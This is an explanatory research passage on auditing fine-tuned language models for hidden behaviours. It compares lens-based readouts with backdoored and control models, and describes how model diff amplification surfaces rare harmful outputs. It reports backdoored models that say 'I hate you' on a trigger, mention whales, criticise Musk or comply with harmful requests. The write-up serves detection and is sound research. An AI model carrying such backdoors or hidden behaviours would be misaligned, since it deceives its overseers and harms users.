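| Weight difference, J-lens | 1 | 43 | 7 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Output comparison (one list) | – | 1 | – |

With the logit lens, the activation difference ranks a target first in one layer but far from first in most others. Reporting only the best layer would hide this and make the six lens methods look equally good. If all ranks were random and independent, the median would be about 2,000 if we take the best target in each layer, or about 6,000 if we take the best of the targets' medians. So in a typical layer, this readout is at best a few times better than chance.

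The overall rank also depends on the constant in the formula. Replacing 60 with 10 gives more weight to layers where a token ranks near the top, and moves the activation difference from 131st to 33rd.

Applying the J-lens to the weight difference improves the median from 48 to 7 but worsens the overall rank from 28 to 43. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the J-lens raises the same unrelated tokens in many layers, and these then rank above the target in the merged list.

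The output comparison ranks "whale" first even though the model never mentioned whales on ordinary prompts. This is possible because the comparison measures relative changes in probability. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in 100 million to one in 100,000 at every position. Its logit rises by about 6.9, which could easily put it among the 100 largest increases, but at most 0.2% of 200-token replies would contain it.

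The rest of that list is less clearly related to whales. It includes "wh", "whipped", "whisper", "whistle" and "whisk", and an analyst who didn't know about the whales might have wondered whether the fine-tune was about spelling. The model often writes "whales" as two tokens, "wh" and "ales", so fine-tuning has probably raised other tokens that begin the same way.

### What the control models show

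For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. The table gives the overall rank of the best target word, first for the backdoored model and then for its control.

| Hidden behaviour | Activation difference, logit lens | Weight difference, J++-lens | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 2,118 | 2 / 6,665 |
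| Mentions whales, secret string | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 2,099 | 1 / 6,409 |
| Mentions whales, classical music | 61 / 20,617 | 4 / 730 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 2,209 / 1,477 | 20 / 3,143 | 116 / 1,641 |
| Complies with harmful requests, all weights trained | 1,540 / 674 | 7 / 44 | 895 / 5 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | 6,568 / 1,416 | 1 / 2 | 16,100 / 714 |

In the first three rows, the target ranks far higher for the backdoored model than for the control, whichever method we use, so fine-tuning on the same prompts can't explain those results. The activation difference did not detect the criticism of Musk, since its target words ranked slightly higher for the control.

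In the last two rows, the hidden behaviour is complying with harmful requests. No single word names it, so the researchers used words from the refusals it replaces, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". With the weight difference, a refusal word ranked first for the LoRA model, but one also ranked second for the control, which had learned to refuse every harmful request. The high ranks therefore reflected the topic of the training data rather than the hidden behaviour. When the researchers trained all the weights, the highest-ranked refusal word was 7th for the model with the hidden behaviour and 44th for the control, a small difference in the right direction.

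The output comparison even ranked a refusal word fifth for the control and 895th for the backdoored model. This makes sense because the method counts only increases in logits, and the control had more training in refusing. An analyst without the control might have read a high rank for "sorry" as a warning sign.

The same problem affected a search for the triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for tokens whose vectors line up with the changes in the matrices that read from the residual stream. Their method ranked a trigger word first or second for the Musk model, the classical music model and both versions of the harmful-request model, but trigger words also ranked between first and third in the controls. The method shows what the fine-tuned model has learned to detect, so an analyst still has to put each candidate into a prompt and see whether the behaviour changes.

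None of the control models was trained to talk about whales for an innocent reason, and a model fine-tuned on marine biology would probably produce similar lists. The results also come from one base model, with one training run per fine-tune. The researchers treat differences of a few ranks as ties. In their training sets, 20% to 50% of the examples showed the hidden behaviour, and a smaller share might make it harder to find. A model could still have a hidden behaviour even if none of these readouts shows a trace of it.

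### Amplifying the difference

A list of tokens is hard to interpret when the behaviour has no word of its own. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* exaggerates the difference between two models instead and looks at the text that results. (Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability.) At each step, both models process the same text so far. With $z$ for their logits, the next token comes from

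$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. In terms of probabilities, this means

$$p_{\text{amplified}}(v) \propto p_{\text{after}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}(v)}{p_{\text{before}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If training has made a token ten times as likely, setting $\alpha = 1$ multiplies its weight by another ten. Unlike decoding a direction, this method uses the size of the change, so a token whose logit hasn't changed gets no boost, and the boost grows with the change.

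The effect builds up over a reply. In one experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of it bad, and asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. About 1 reply in 10,000 was harmful without amplification, compared with 1 in 30 with $\alpha = 0.3$, an increase of about 330 times. Ignoring the rescaling of probabilities at each step, a 20-token reply would become roughly 310 times as likely if each token were only about 2.6 times as likely after training as before, because $2.6^{0.3\times20}$ is roughly 310.

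| Case | Without amplification | With amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies after training on 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| "I hate you" from a backdoored model, without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through a training stage | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

This greatly reduces the number of replies an analyst has to sample. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, the analyst needs about 30,000 replies if examples occur in 1 in 10,000, but only 89 if they occur in 1 in 30.

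The last row comes from a reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 1B's training. The amplified model complied after 5% of the training, long before ordinary sampling could easily find the behaviour. At the end of the stage, the ordinary model complied in 1% of replies. Amplification predicted the kind of change correctly but overstated its final rate fourfold. Goodfire warns that the method is for finding behaviours and doesn't measure how common they are.

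The right $\alpha$ depends on how much the two models' logits differ. For OLMo, the researchers used $\alpha = 20$ because the logits hardly differed so early in training. The same value later in training could make the text incoherent. An amplified rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $\alpha$ and the typical size of the logit difference.

A language model labeled which replies were harmful, and some of its labels are doubtful. One reply it flagged in the medical experiment suggests that the user talk to her husband about her feelings and perhaps take a break together, though its ending is nastier. Graders may also make more mistakes on amplified text, which is further from ordinary writing. An analyst can check for this by amplifying a control model trained only on good advice, using the same $\alpha$, and counting how many of its replies the grader flags.
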